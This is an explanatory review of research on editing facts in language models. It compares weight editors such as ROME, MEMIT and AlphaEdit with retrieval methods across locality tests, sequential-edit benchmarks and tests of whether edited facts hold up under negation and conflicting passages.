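A locality test asks only a few questions about each edit, usually short factual ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), who later wrote *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed how much this can miss in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. They measured edited models' perplexity on ordinary human text, which is high when a model assigns the text low probability. They also tested the models on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing scores 50%. The table shows two edits to GPT-2 XL.

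| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Maker of Apple's Motion software → Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.7 | 54.6 |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University → Toronto | 0 | 68.4 | 70.8 |

The Motion edit severely damaged the model but got a perfect locality score. The Vanderbilt edit got the worst possible score, although the model's general performance did not change.

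Average scores hide edits that ruin the whole model because such edits are rare. Single ROME edits from CounterFact pushed perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama-2-7b. If the experiment covered all 21,919 records, 85 is 0.4% of them, so even a locality score of zero on every one would lower the average by less than half a point. Yet applying just one of these edits to a deployed model would make it unusable. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most of these edits had a single common word as the subject at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft".

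### General ability tests after editing

Researchers can look for wider damage by giving edited models the tests that developers use for new models. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B one after another and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

| Edits | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | PMET (%) | MEND (%) |
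|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | – | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer produces usable answers. After 100 ROME edits, it answered a simple arithmetic question by writing "4. 4. 4." over and over.

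These numbers are not fixed limits for each editor. PMET left Llama-2-7B intact after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's score to zero after 20. With 107 ordinary CounterFact edits on Llama-2-7b, Yang and colleagues also got nearly the opposite of the table's results. ROME barely changed the model's MMLU score, from 36.9% to 36.8%, while MEND reduced it to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. The difference may come from the settings, the software or the particular edits. Restoring the original weights after each edit, the software error that Singh describes, would also produce MEND's flat scores in the table, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

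Some editing methods fail much sooner. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a single edit with Knowledge Neurons lowered LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks tested, including summarization and dialogue. They attribute such damage to excessive changes in the weights. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the parts of an update that change the weights most relative to their original values.

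More recent editors keep models working through more edits, at least in their developers' tests. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) tracks models over 10,000 CounterFact edits. Scores drop sharply at some point with AlphaEdit, RECT and two other editors, often to near the level of guessing, but not with GEdit, the paper's own method. Its MMLU test has only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about 7 points and the test can detect a collapse but not a moderate loss. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) likewise reports serious damage from thousands of simultaneous MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits and almost none from its own method.

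Such results may not carry over to other kinds of edit. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced the editor MOSE and reported that it preserved general abilities through 500 rounds of ten CounterFact edits each. *ManiEdit* (2026) edited longer texts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With MOSE, the model had lost much of its accuracy on three language tasks by 200 edits and nearly all of it by 500. With RECT, accuracy was near zero after 100 edits. The method that preserved accuracy was again the one the paper introduced.

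Even the order of the edits can affect the results. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three orders. MMLU fell from 62.8% to 27.5%, 24.5% or 51.8%, depending on the order. In the main runs, three of the five combinations of model and editor ended near chance, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

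### Choosing tests that detect the damage

A stable score on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU does not rule out harm. After Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7b, its score on PIQA, another multiple-choice test, fell only from 78.5% to 70.7%. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, where it had to write the answer itself, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. The multiple-choice result would badly mislead anyone running a question-answering service.

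Pohl and colleagues ran six groups of general tests on edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and most showed hardly any difference between editors. The two informative tests were LAMBADA, where the model predicts a missing word from a longer passage, and HellaSwag, where it picks the right ending for a text. MEMIT did the least damage on these two. The retrieval baseline also lost accuracy, because the stored edits it adds to each prompt were unrelated to these tests.

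MMLU can fail to distinguish between editors when researchers edit one passage at a time. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, cite earlier work in which every editor stayed within 1.2% of the unedited model. They built 5,925 locality items from related Wikipedia articles, unrelated articles and simple facts, and compared each of the edited model's answers with its answer before the edit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, word overlap with the earlier answers ranged from 47.9% for ROME to 63.1% for AlphaEdit on one of their two datasets. However, AlphaEdit had barely learned the passages, and harmless rewording also lowers word overlap.

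Anand tested whether an edited model can judge retrieved documents about facts that nobody edited, which neither locality questions nor MMLU cover. After 1,000 edits with a cautious version of LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exactly the same MMLU score as before. But when the model received a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. With MEMIT it fell to 45.4%. The harm seems to come from editing and not from just any change to the weights, because random changes of the same size as the LoRA edits hardly affected a related measure, how well the model's confidence separated its right choices from its wrong ones. The drop should be smaller in ordinary use, since real searches would seldom return such a difficult mix for every question.

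## Tests with many edits and real changes in the world

An operator who keeps a model up to date edits the same copy repeatedly. A benchmark score from single edits is useful to that operator only if it predicts how the model will answer after hundreds or thousands of edits.

### A thousand corrections to one model

Yang and colleagues took 1,000 QAEdit questions that all three of their models got wrong before editing. They edited each model to correct its answers one at a time, without restoring the weights between edits. After the last edit, they tested each model using WILD, their protocol in which the model writes its own answer and stops on its own. In the table, R is reliability and L is locality.

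| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat: R (%) | L (%) | Mistral-7b: R (%) | L (%) | Llama-3-8b: R (%) | L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 19.5 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

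ROME, MEMIT and MEND corrected between 33% and 69% of errors when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 edits in a row, they scored almost zero on either measure, so the models had lost their old answers without gaining the new ones. Scores for GRACE and WISE changed much less, mainly because these methods had corrected so few errors with single edits.

FT-M still gives 40.5% of the new answers on average, but its locality is at most 20.4%, so the edited model answers most other questions differently from before and is hardly usable. Yang and colleagues attribute FT-M's better reliability to training the current weights at every step. The other weight-changing editors rely on a network or statistics prepared from the original model, which presumably fit less well as the weights change.

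Yang and colleagues write that the methods other than FT-M average only 9.3% reliability, but that figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%. The 21.3% average for locality is also misleading, since most of it comes from GRACE and the other methods average about 4%.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND also collapse under the older protocol, which uses teacher forcing, and none of them scores above 11.4%. But WISE scores 80.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat under that protocol, compared with 19.5% under WILD, and FT-M scores 92.5% on Llama-3-8b, compared with 22.9% under WILD.

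An operator could also collect corrections and apply them in batches. Yang and colleagues tried batches of up to 80 edits for FT-M, 16 for MEND and 1,000 for MEMIT, the most that fitted into 80 GB of graphics memory. MEND still scored zero. On Llama-3-8b, neither of the others reached 30% after 1,000 edits. FT-M did best with one edit at a time, perhaps because in a batch it reduces the total error but learns individual facts less well. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch. To use MEMIT this way, an operator would have to restore the original weights and reapply the whole list whenever a new correction arrived.

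In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch scored well at first, but its score dropped sharply as they added more. Later batches scored lower even when first tested.

### A stream of changes from Wikidata

QAEdit corrects a model's mistakes on quiz and search questions, most of which have answers that don't change. To test editing on a stream of new information, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit from successive versions of Wikidata. Their automatic pipeline has seven steps:

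1. Download the latest snapshot of Wikidata and compare it with the previous one, to separate unchanged facts from new or altered ones.
2. Remove circular facts, names in non-Roman characters, single characters, phrases of more than about five words, and any subject and relation with more than one object.
3. For locality, pair each changed fact with another fact that has a similar subject and relation but a different object.
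4. For multi-hop questions, join two changed facts if the object of one is the subject of the other. For example, the podcast is named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod. Only about 3.9% of the changed facts can be joined.
5. Have GPT-3.5 turn the facts into questions. GPT-4o-mini writes the multi-hop questions and leaves out the middle link.
6. Have GPT-4o-mini reword each edit question, once plainly and once in the voice of a character such as a detective, a pirate or a caveman.
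7. Check that each question contains the subject and relation without giving away the answer, and that the answer is the right object.

The first version covers eight intervals between 1 February and 1 July 2024. Each interval has between 26,790 and 121,754 questions, for a total of 506,035. The pipeline can add new intervals as Wikidata releases more snapshots.

Thede and colleagues tested four editors that change or add weights. On Llama-2-7b, ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME (a more stable version of ROME) collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell steadily and returned to the unedited model's level within 10,000 edits, about 2% of the benchmark.

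They also tried two general techniques on the full stream. One was LoRA fine-tuning, with ten passes over each interval's facts. In a variant with merging, they averaged the weights after each interval, giving the old weights three times the influence of the new ones:

w_merged = 0.75 × w_old + 0.25 × w_new

The other technique, retrieval, stored every edit question with its answer, found the two stored questions closest to the incoming one, and put both question-answer pairs in the prompt. The table shows results averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

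| Method | Edit questions (%) | Rewordings (%) | Character voices (%) | Multi-hop (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |

Plain LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 edits, then gradually fell to the unedited model's level or below. Its average is also low because it scored only 29.2% on the edit questions with Mistral-7b. Merging made LoRA slower to learn at first but much more stable, and learning new facts sometimes improved its recall of earlier ones.

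The comparison with ROME is not quite even, because LoRA was trained on tens of thousands of facts together in ten passes, whereas ROME writes each fact once. An operator who collected that many facts before training would leave some corrections waiting for weeks.

These percentages probably overstate how many questions the models would answer correctly for a user. The experiments build on EasyEdit, whose usual scoring uses teacher forcing and gives partial credit for matching tokens. That would explain how unedited models of this size score 45.4% on facts as obscure as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor. Thede and colleagues also list 82% of the questions as unsolved. This is hard to reconcile with 45.4% unless the 82% includes every question that at least one model missed, or the 45.4% includes partial credit.

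The locality column also uses reference answers, despite the paper's formula, so the unedited models score well below 100%. A rise from 45.0% to 55.7% may be partly because training on short answers made the models answer other questions in the expected form.

If editing broke no answers that were already right, LoRA with merging corrected about a third of the models' wrong answers: (63.3 − 45.4) / (100 − 45.4) = 33%. That is far better than the specialized editors did, but much too low for an operator who needs a particular correction to work.

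### Why retrieval scores so well

When a test question repeats an edit question word for word, the closest entry in the store is that same question with its answer, so the model only has to copy the answer. The 97.1% therefore shows that looking up a stored question works, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would answer users.

Accuracy on reworded questions is a better guide to real question answering. Retrieval still leads by a wide margin, with 84.3% on plain rewordings and 72.6% on rewordings in character voices. But its accuracy on reworded questions from earlier intervals declined as the store filled up, because the search returned more irrelevant entries. So a retrieval system can also lose old edits, even though nothing has overwritten them. Retrieving more entries helps with rewordings, but a response takes three times as long with 100 entries in the prompt as with one.

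Retrieval helped least on multi-hop questions, where it scored 48.6% compared with 40.1% for the unedited models. For example, a question about the maker of the product that podcasts are named after doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar questions has little to match. The search found the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both for only 10% of the questions. The models did barely better with both facts in the prompt than with the first alone. A system that breaks the question into steps and searches after each one, as MeLLo does for MQuAKE, could avoid the search problem, but Thede and colleagues did not test one.

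### How closely Wikidata's changes match the world's

WikiBigEdit is more realistic than CounterFact because its targets are facts that somebody thought worth recording. But an edit to Wikidata often does not reflect a recent change in the world. Two of the benchmark's examples concern Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, and which continent Krasnodar belongs to. Volunteers had added or revised these facts during the period, but the answers had not changed. Among the 10,409 questions with a known date, the largest concentration is in 2024, but many concern much earlier years.

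If Wikidata records an old fact for the first time, the edit may not test whether a model can replace an answer, because the model may already give the right one or have none to replace. A change of prime minister does test this, since the old answer appeared many times in the training data. The five models did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones, so their average over the whole stream is higher than their score on recent facts.

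Step 2 may also remove some real changes. Wikidata often keeps former office-holders alongside the current one, so an office that has changed hands can have several objects. Whether Step 2 excludes these cases depends on how the pipeline treats entries with end dates.

Some of the questions are also unnatural. One of the multi-hop questions that GPT-4o-mini was given to imitate is "Who owns the instance of Intelligent Land Investments?", with the answer "Entrepreneur". The pirate and caveman voices vary the wording more than most benchmarks do, but not in the way that users' questions vary.

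Half a million edits in five months is also far more than most operators would want to make. They would edit only the facts their users ask about. For them, the collapse of ROME and MEMIT within a few hundred edits is more informative than the results at the end of the stream.

### Scores after one edit and after a thousand

Ren and colleagues tested how the same editors perform as the number of edits grows. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with zsRE facts, let the model generate up to 50 tokens per answer, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether the answer meant the same as the target. Human annotators gave the same verdict on 96% of 250 sampled answers. The table gives reliability in per cent, and the last row covers the full dataset of more than 1,000 edits.

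| Edits | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 79 | 80 | 18 | 3 |
| 10 | 83 | 74 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 83 | 73 | 43 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 | 83 | 75 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 84 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 500 | 80 | 71 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT score within 4 points of each other after one edit. ROME has failed completely by 50 edits, and MEMIT by 1,000. MEMIT still scores 71% at 500 edits, so a developer who tested it only that far and then used it for more edits would have had little reason to expect a collapse.

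Choosing an editor's settings by its single-edit score can make it perform worse over a long sequence of edits. AlphaEdit, for example, has a setting that penalizes large weight changes. With a penalty of 1, its reliability on zsRE was 86.6% for single edits but 37.2% after the full sequence. With a penalty of 10, it was 65.0% for single edits and 66.7% after the sequence. On WikiData-counterfact, a dataset of false edits about popular subjects, reliability fell from 65.0% to zero with the weaker penalty and from 44.9% to 19.8% with the stronger one.

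The next table compares AlphaEdit after all the zsRE edits with two methods that leave the original weights unchanged. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) is a retrieval baseline that searches stored text, filters the results and puts the relevant facts in the prompt.

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
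| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit lowered locality from the unedited model's 14.3% to 8.4%, losing about two-fifths of the correct answers. That loss is serious, but much smaller than the 8.4% alone suggests. The unedited model scores low because the judge compares its answers with reference answers that the model mostly doesn't know. On WikiData-counterfact, AlphaEdit lost nearly all the correct answers, falling from 30.2% to 1.3%, while SCR scored 28.4%.

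Ren and colleagues also checked, token by token, whether editing changed the models' answers to unrelated questions. After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, only 1.3% of the answers were identical to those before editing. With SCR, which uses retrieval, 46.0% were identical, so more than half changed even though the number of correct answers hardly fell. Many of the changes must therefore be differences in wording, or one wrong answer replaced by another.

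The largest gap is in the portability column, which gives the share of correct answers to questions that depend on an edited fact. AlphaEdit raised this share by about 5 points, and SCR raised it by 43. GRACE did no better than the unedited model on these questions or on rewordings, since neither kind of question closely matches a stored one.

AlphaEdit's results did not carry over to every model. Its reliability after the full zsRE sequence was close to zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, regardless of which penalty Ren and colleagues used or whether they ran EasyEdit or the original code. Its reliability was 28.1% on Llama-2-13B and 46.0% on a reasoning model based on Llama. ROME failed even on the larger Qwen3-14B, where its reliability dropped from 68.5% after single edits to 0.1% after the sequence.

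ROME and MEMIT failed within 1,000 sequential edits in three studies. The studies used different facts and partly different models, but all relied on EasyEdit, so a fault in its versions of these editors would affect all three.

### The cost of retrieval

Retrieval methods store edits quickly but take longer to answer questions. Ren and colleagues timed AlphaEdit and the retrieval method SCR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 edits and 50-token answers. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per question. SCR stored a fact almost instantly but took 1.75 seconds per question. Thede and colleagues likewise found that retrieval at most doubled the response time, even with all of WikiBigEdit stored.

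From these times, the point at which weight editing becomes cheaper is

14.07 / (1.75 − 0.83) ≈ 15 questions per edit

With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit would have saved computing time once users had asked roughly 15,000 questions on any subject. A busy service would reach that number quickly, so weight editing has a real speed advantage, but this is useful only if the edited model answers correctly.

When the store grew from 100 to 1,000 facts, SCR's response time rose by only a few hundredths of a second, but its reliability fell. It dropped from 95% to 86% when SCR used the three closest facts, and from 80% to 76% when it used only the closest one. Ren and colleagues describe SCR as robust to these settings, but an operator would probably notice these differences in reliability.

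To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also gave the edited models access to SCR's retrieved facts. If the two methods complemented each other, the combination should have done best. After the full zsRE sequence, AlphaEdit with retrieval had 81.9% reliability and 26.8% portability, compared with 84.4% and 46.4% for the unedited model with retrieval. ROME and MEMIT scored zero even with retrieval. Editing had apparently made the models worse at using the retrieved facts.

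Retrieval also did better with descriptions of events, which often contain several facts. Ren and colleagues tested this on the ELKEN benchmark, using GPT-4o to split each event into triples for the weight editors, while SCR received the original text. After sequential editing of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 14.2% on questions about the events and SCR scored 53.0%. The difference in input explains some of this gap, but an operator would also have to convert news into triples before using a weight editor.

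On Qwen3-14B, SCR's reliability was 49.3% when the store held a single fact and 85.4% when it held the full dataset. A larger store should make the search harder, so something else must have differed between the two tests. SCR's advantage over weight editing in long sequences is too large for this discrepancy to reverse, but comparisons of single edits on that model are less certain.

### A geometric explanation

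Ren and colleagues also propose an explanation of why edits that work one at a time can ruin a model together. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), which can be treated as a point in space. Across many texts, these points spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others.

Suppose the researchers record the points for *n* texts. The typical distance from the centre in direction *k* is σₖ/√n, where σₖ is a singular value, a standard measure of spread. If an edit moves a point by cₖ in that direction, the relative change is

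Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Small edits can cause large relative distortions in directions where points have little spread. A shift of 0.02 is negligible if points typically lie 10 from the centre (R = 0.002), but it is twice the typical distance if they lie 0.01 from it (R = 2).

If *T* edits all push the same way by similar amounts, the distortions add up:

Rₖ after *T* edits ≈ T × Rₖ after one edit

On this account, a single-edit test predicts little about later edits because the model may still answer correctly while the distortion is small. The test doesn't measure how much more distortion the model can tolerate.

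The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that some directions have very little spread. This is well supported, since in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest. The second is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, which Ren and colleagues found reasonable in many of the edited layers. The third is that the directions do not change, but Ren and colleagues found that those with little spread shift quickly during sequential editing, so the formula for *T* edits describes an idealized case. They expect real damage to be worse, but edits that push in different directions could partly cancel out.

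It is less clear whether the distortion causes the wrong answers. Reliability fell as the distortion grew, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and −0.77 for WISE, but anything that increases with the number of edits would correlate with falling scores. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The single-edit measurements fit the explanation poorly. One edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME pushed R above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in every layer reported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet about 80% of such edits worked. One MEND edit did so in at most 0.34% of directions, but MEND collapsed first, within ten edits. A developer therefore can't use the share of distorted directions to predict which editor will keep working over many edits. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis that experiments could refute, and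 they don't rule out success with better-constrained weight editing.

### Editors designed for long sequences

Some researchers think the poor results come from particular methods and weak baselines. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that ordinary fine-tuning with two small changes could match or beat specialized editors when making many edits at once. One change was to train only on the words of the edit target, as FT-M does. The comparison focused on a combined edit score, so it is weaker evidence about written answers.

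*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) goes further and argues that fine-tuning is seen as a weak baseline because existing implementations are flawed. Its method, LocFT-BF, trains parts of the model chosen by comparing many positions. The paper reports that LocFT-BF outperforms the leading editors and works with 100,000 edits and on models of up to 72 billion parameters, about ten times the size of most models in this field. The WikiBigEdit results give some support to the claim that fine-tuning is better than its reputation, since LoRA with merging kept improving on the unedited models long after ROME and MEMIT had collapsed. FT-M's reliability on QAEdit also supports this claim, but its weak locality shows that it changes unrelated answers as well.

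*UltraEdit* (2025) makes the largest claim, that a model can remain stable through 2 million edits. The method needs no trained editor, labelled subject or external memory. It calculates each weight change directly and rescales its inputs using statistics that it updates as edits arrive. The paper reports editing more than seven times as fast as the previous leading methods, with less than a quarter of the graphics memory. It also introduces a benchmark of over 2 million edits.

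Stability through 2 million edits would show that weight editing does not always destroy a model, but it does not measure how many of the edited facts the model would state correctly. In the test by Gu and colleagues, UltraEdit's reliability was much lower when an LLM judge marked the model's own replies than with teacher forcing. The number of edits is therefore hard to interpret without a score for the model's own replies after that many edits.

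GLIME, the method of Jung and colleagues, has been tested this way. It edits the weights one fact at a time, using ordinary training with three safeguards. It keeps training the model to prefer good replies when answering unrelated requests, it repeats three earlier edits at each step, and it removes any part of a weight change that would interfere with directions important to earlier edits. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the edits. Except on the multiple-choice questions, the model wrote its own answers, which were scored by a form of string matching.

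| Test | AlphaEdit (%) | GLIME (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected MQuAKE: reliability | 60.4 | 83.0 | 3.5 |
| Rewordings | 51.4 | 80.0 | 4.6 |
| Multiple choice | 43.4 | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| Multi-hop | 7.9 | 18.4 | 6.0 |
| Locality | 20.9 | 37.9 | 71.4 |
| zsRE (743 edits): reliability | 53.8 | 67.0 | 2.1 |
| Rewordings | 45.1 | 59.8 | 1.4 |
| Locality | 18.7 | 13.3 | 20.3 |

GLIME's 83.0% is strong evidence that some editors can preserve most of their edits through a long sequence, and its score on rewordings is almost as high. It did less well on locality, which measures whether answers to other questions stay the same. GRACE rarely changes those answers, so its locality scores roughly show what the unedited model would get. Compared with those scores, GLIME lost about half of the correct answers on MQuAKE and a third on zsRE, where AlphaEdit did better. GLIME also got most multi-hop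 questions wrong.

Results vary between studies even when the model writes its own answers. On the same model, AlphaEdit scored 53.8% here and 69.5% in the zsRE test by Ren and colleagues. The two tests differ in number of edits, dataset version and how they mark answers, so neither figure is a general success rate for AlphaEdit.

Retrieval methods have also improved. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small separate model selects the retrieved facts that are relevant to a question. If none are, the original model answers alone. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the relevant facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, so that the model is less likely to repeat that answer.

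After sequential edits from zsRE, LightEdit scored 95.4% for reliability, 94.8% for generalization and 99.7% for locality, while AlphaEdit scored 91.4%, 57.3% and 37.9%. These scores probably include partial credit for matching tokens, because the unedited model already scored 28.5% for reliability, compared with 2.7% in the test by Ren and colleagues. LightEdit's high locality score depends on the small model recognizing unrelated questions, which is fairly easy on zsRE because most of them have nothing to do with the edits.

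LightEdit's lead over other retrieval methods varied by dataset. RECIPE, which trains its components for editing, had 92.3% reliability on zsRE but 56.8% on questions from RippleEdits, where LightEdit scored 98.5%. The LightEdit paper attributes RECIPE's drop to testing on data unlike its training data. An operator's corrections would also differ from any benchmark's training data, so a retrieval system with trained components needs testing on the operator's own questions.

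## Tests of whether an edited fact survives in use

Most of the scores so far come from short questions that require the edited fact. People also mention facts in negative sentences, suggest their own answers, paste in documents, request long pieces of work and argue with the model. Papers from 2025 and 2026 test edited models in several of these situations, and one also includes an edited model that reasons at length before answering.

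### Negated statements

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests edited models with negation. One CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After this edit, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and should complete the same sentence ending in "is not" with something else. The paper tests both prompts. It also reverses the edit, so that the editing method has to make the model write "English" after "is not".

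The table gives results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Each figure is the percentage of items on which the model produced the exact edit target.

| Edit | Sentence to complete | Is "English" right? | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | WikiData-counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … is English | … is | Yes | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
| … is English | … is not | No | 73.1 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 4.2 |
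| … is not English | … is not | Yes | 96.0 | 93.6 | 89.8 | 64.2 |
| … is not English | … is | No | 83.0 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 36.2 |

On CounterFact and zsRE, scores are high in all four rows. An edit that had installed the meaning of the statement would score high in the first and third rows and low in the other two. The edit seems to have tied "Darrieux" to "English", with the words in between making little difference. Ordinary benchmarks include only the first row, where this shortcut scores the same as a proper edit.

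Liu and colleagues compare the shortcut to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which faint noise unrelated to gibbons is added to a picture of a panda and makes the classifier output "gibbon". An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective doesn't require that change to depend on the sentence's meaning.

The design of these editors makes the result less surprising. All nine that Liu and colleagues tested are locate-then-edit methods, which write a fact at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The word "not" can affect the output only later, when the model combines it with the altered state.

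The second row is weaker evidence than the fourth because the paper gives no scores for the unedited model. "Not English" is a natural and true description of a French actress's mother tongue, so an unedited model might often write it too. That doesn't explain the fourth row, where the edit stated that Darrieux's mother tongue was not English and the model then gave English as her mother tongue. However, people are unlikely to correct a model with a negated statement, so the fourth row matters more as evidence about how the edit works than as a practical problem.

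Liu and colleagues write that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, but their own results for Llama on WikiData-counterfact contradict this. The edited models produced the target after "is" in 65.1% to 78.3% of cases, but after "is not" in only 4.2% to 8.2%. The paper does not explain the exception.

The scoring rule again makes a large difference. AlphaEdit's four scores on CounterFact all lie between 94.6% and 99.4% under the dataset's usual probability comparison.

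### Judging a statement true or false

In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the model the whole statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and prompted it to output "True" or "False". They excluded items on which the unedited model gave neither answer and items on which the output was "True" both before and after the edit.

Llama edited with AlphaEdit accepted 76.5% of the statements from CounterFact, 70.9% from zsRE and 33.5% from MQuAKE, well below the scores in the first row of the table. On WikiData-counterfact, it accepted 65.8%, about the same as its direct score. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 86.0% of the targets but accepted only 31.2% of the statements.

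The edited model should accept every statement in this test, so a damaged model that answers "True" to everything would do very well. This may explain an odd result for EMMET, a relative of MEMIT. On MQuAKE, Qwen edited with EMMET produced only 38.2% of the targets but accepted 74.1% of the statements. No other editor got above 16.8%. Adding false statements about the same subjects would show whether the model could still tell true statements from false ones.

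### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues asked the edited model to choose, by letter, between its pre-edit answer to a question and the edit target. Another version added a third option, "I am uncertain". One of their 1,000 zsRE questions is who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally answered "Aubert", and the edit target is John Russell Hind.

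The model edited with AlphaEdit scored 96.16% under teacher forcing and 78.00% when its own answer had to match the target exactly. In the multiple-choice test, it picked the new answer 79.4% of the time, about as often as it wrote it. The model edited with RLEdit wrote the target for 72.5% of questions but picked it for only 41.9%, and with UltraEdit the figures were 58.5% and 37.3%. With RLEdit, the model must therefore have written the new answer but failed to pick it on at least 30.6% of questions. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance".

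After editing with RLEdit, the new answer's log-probability was on average 8.17 higher than the old answer's. If the logarithms are natural, the new answer was about 3,500 times as probable, yet the model still usually picked the old one.

The researchers then added a short passage above the question. The unedited model had written the passage supporting the old answer, Aubert. That passage describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. Another language model wrote the passages supporting the new answer, Hind, and a third person, Karl Ludwig Harding, who was not among the options. The table shows how often the model chose the new answer.

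| Editor | No passage (%) | Passage for the old answer (%) | Passage for the new answer (%) | Passage for a third answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

A single passage undid nearly all of AlphaEdit's edits. The edited model even picked the new answer less often than the unedited model did when given the same passage. This is a concern for operators whose assistants search the web, because old pages stay online after a fact changes. But developers usually want a model to follow the documents it receives, and the drop to 5.9% is partly a sign that the edited model still does.

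The unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time after reading a passage that supported it, more often than models edited with any of the three methods did without a passage.

### Editing the same fact again

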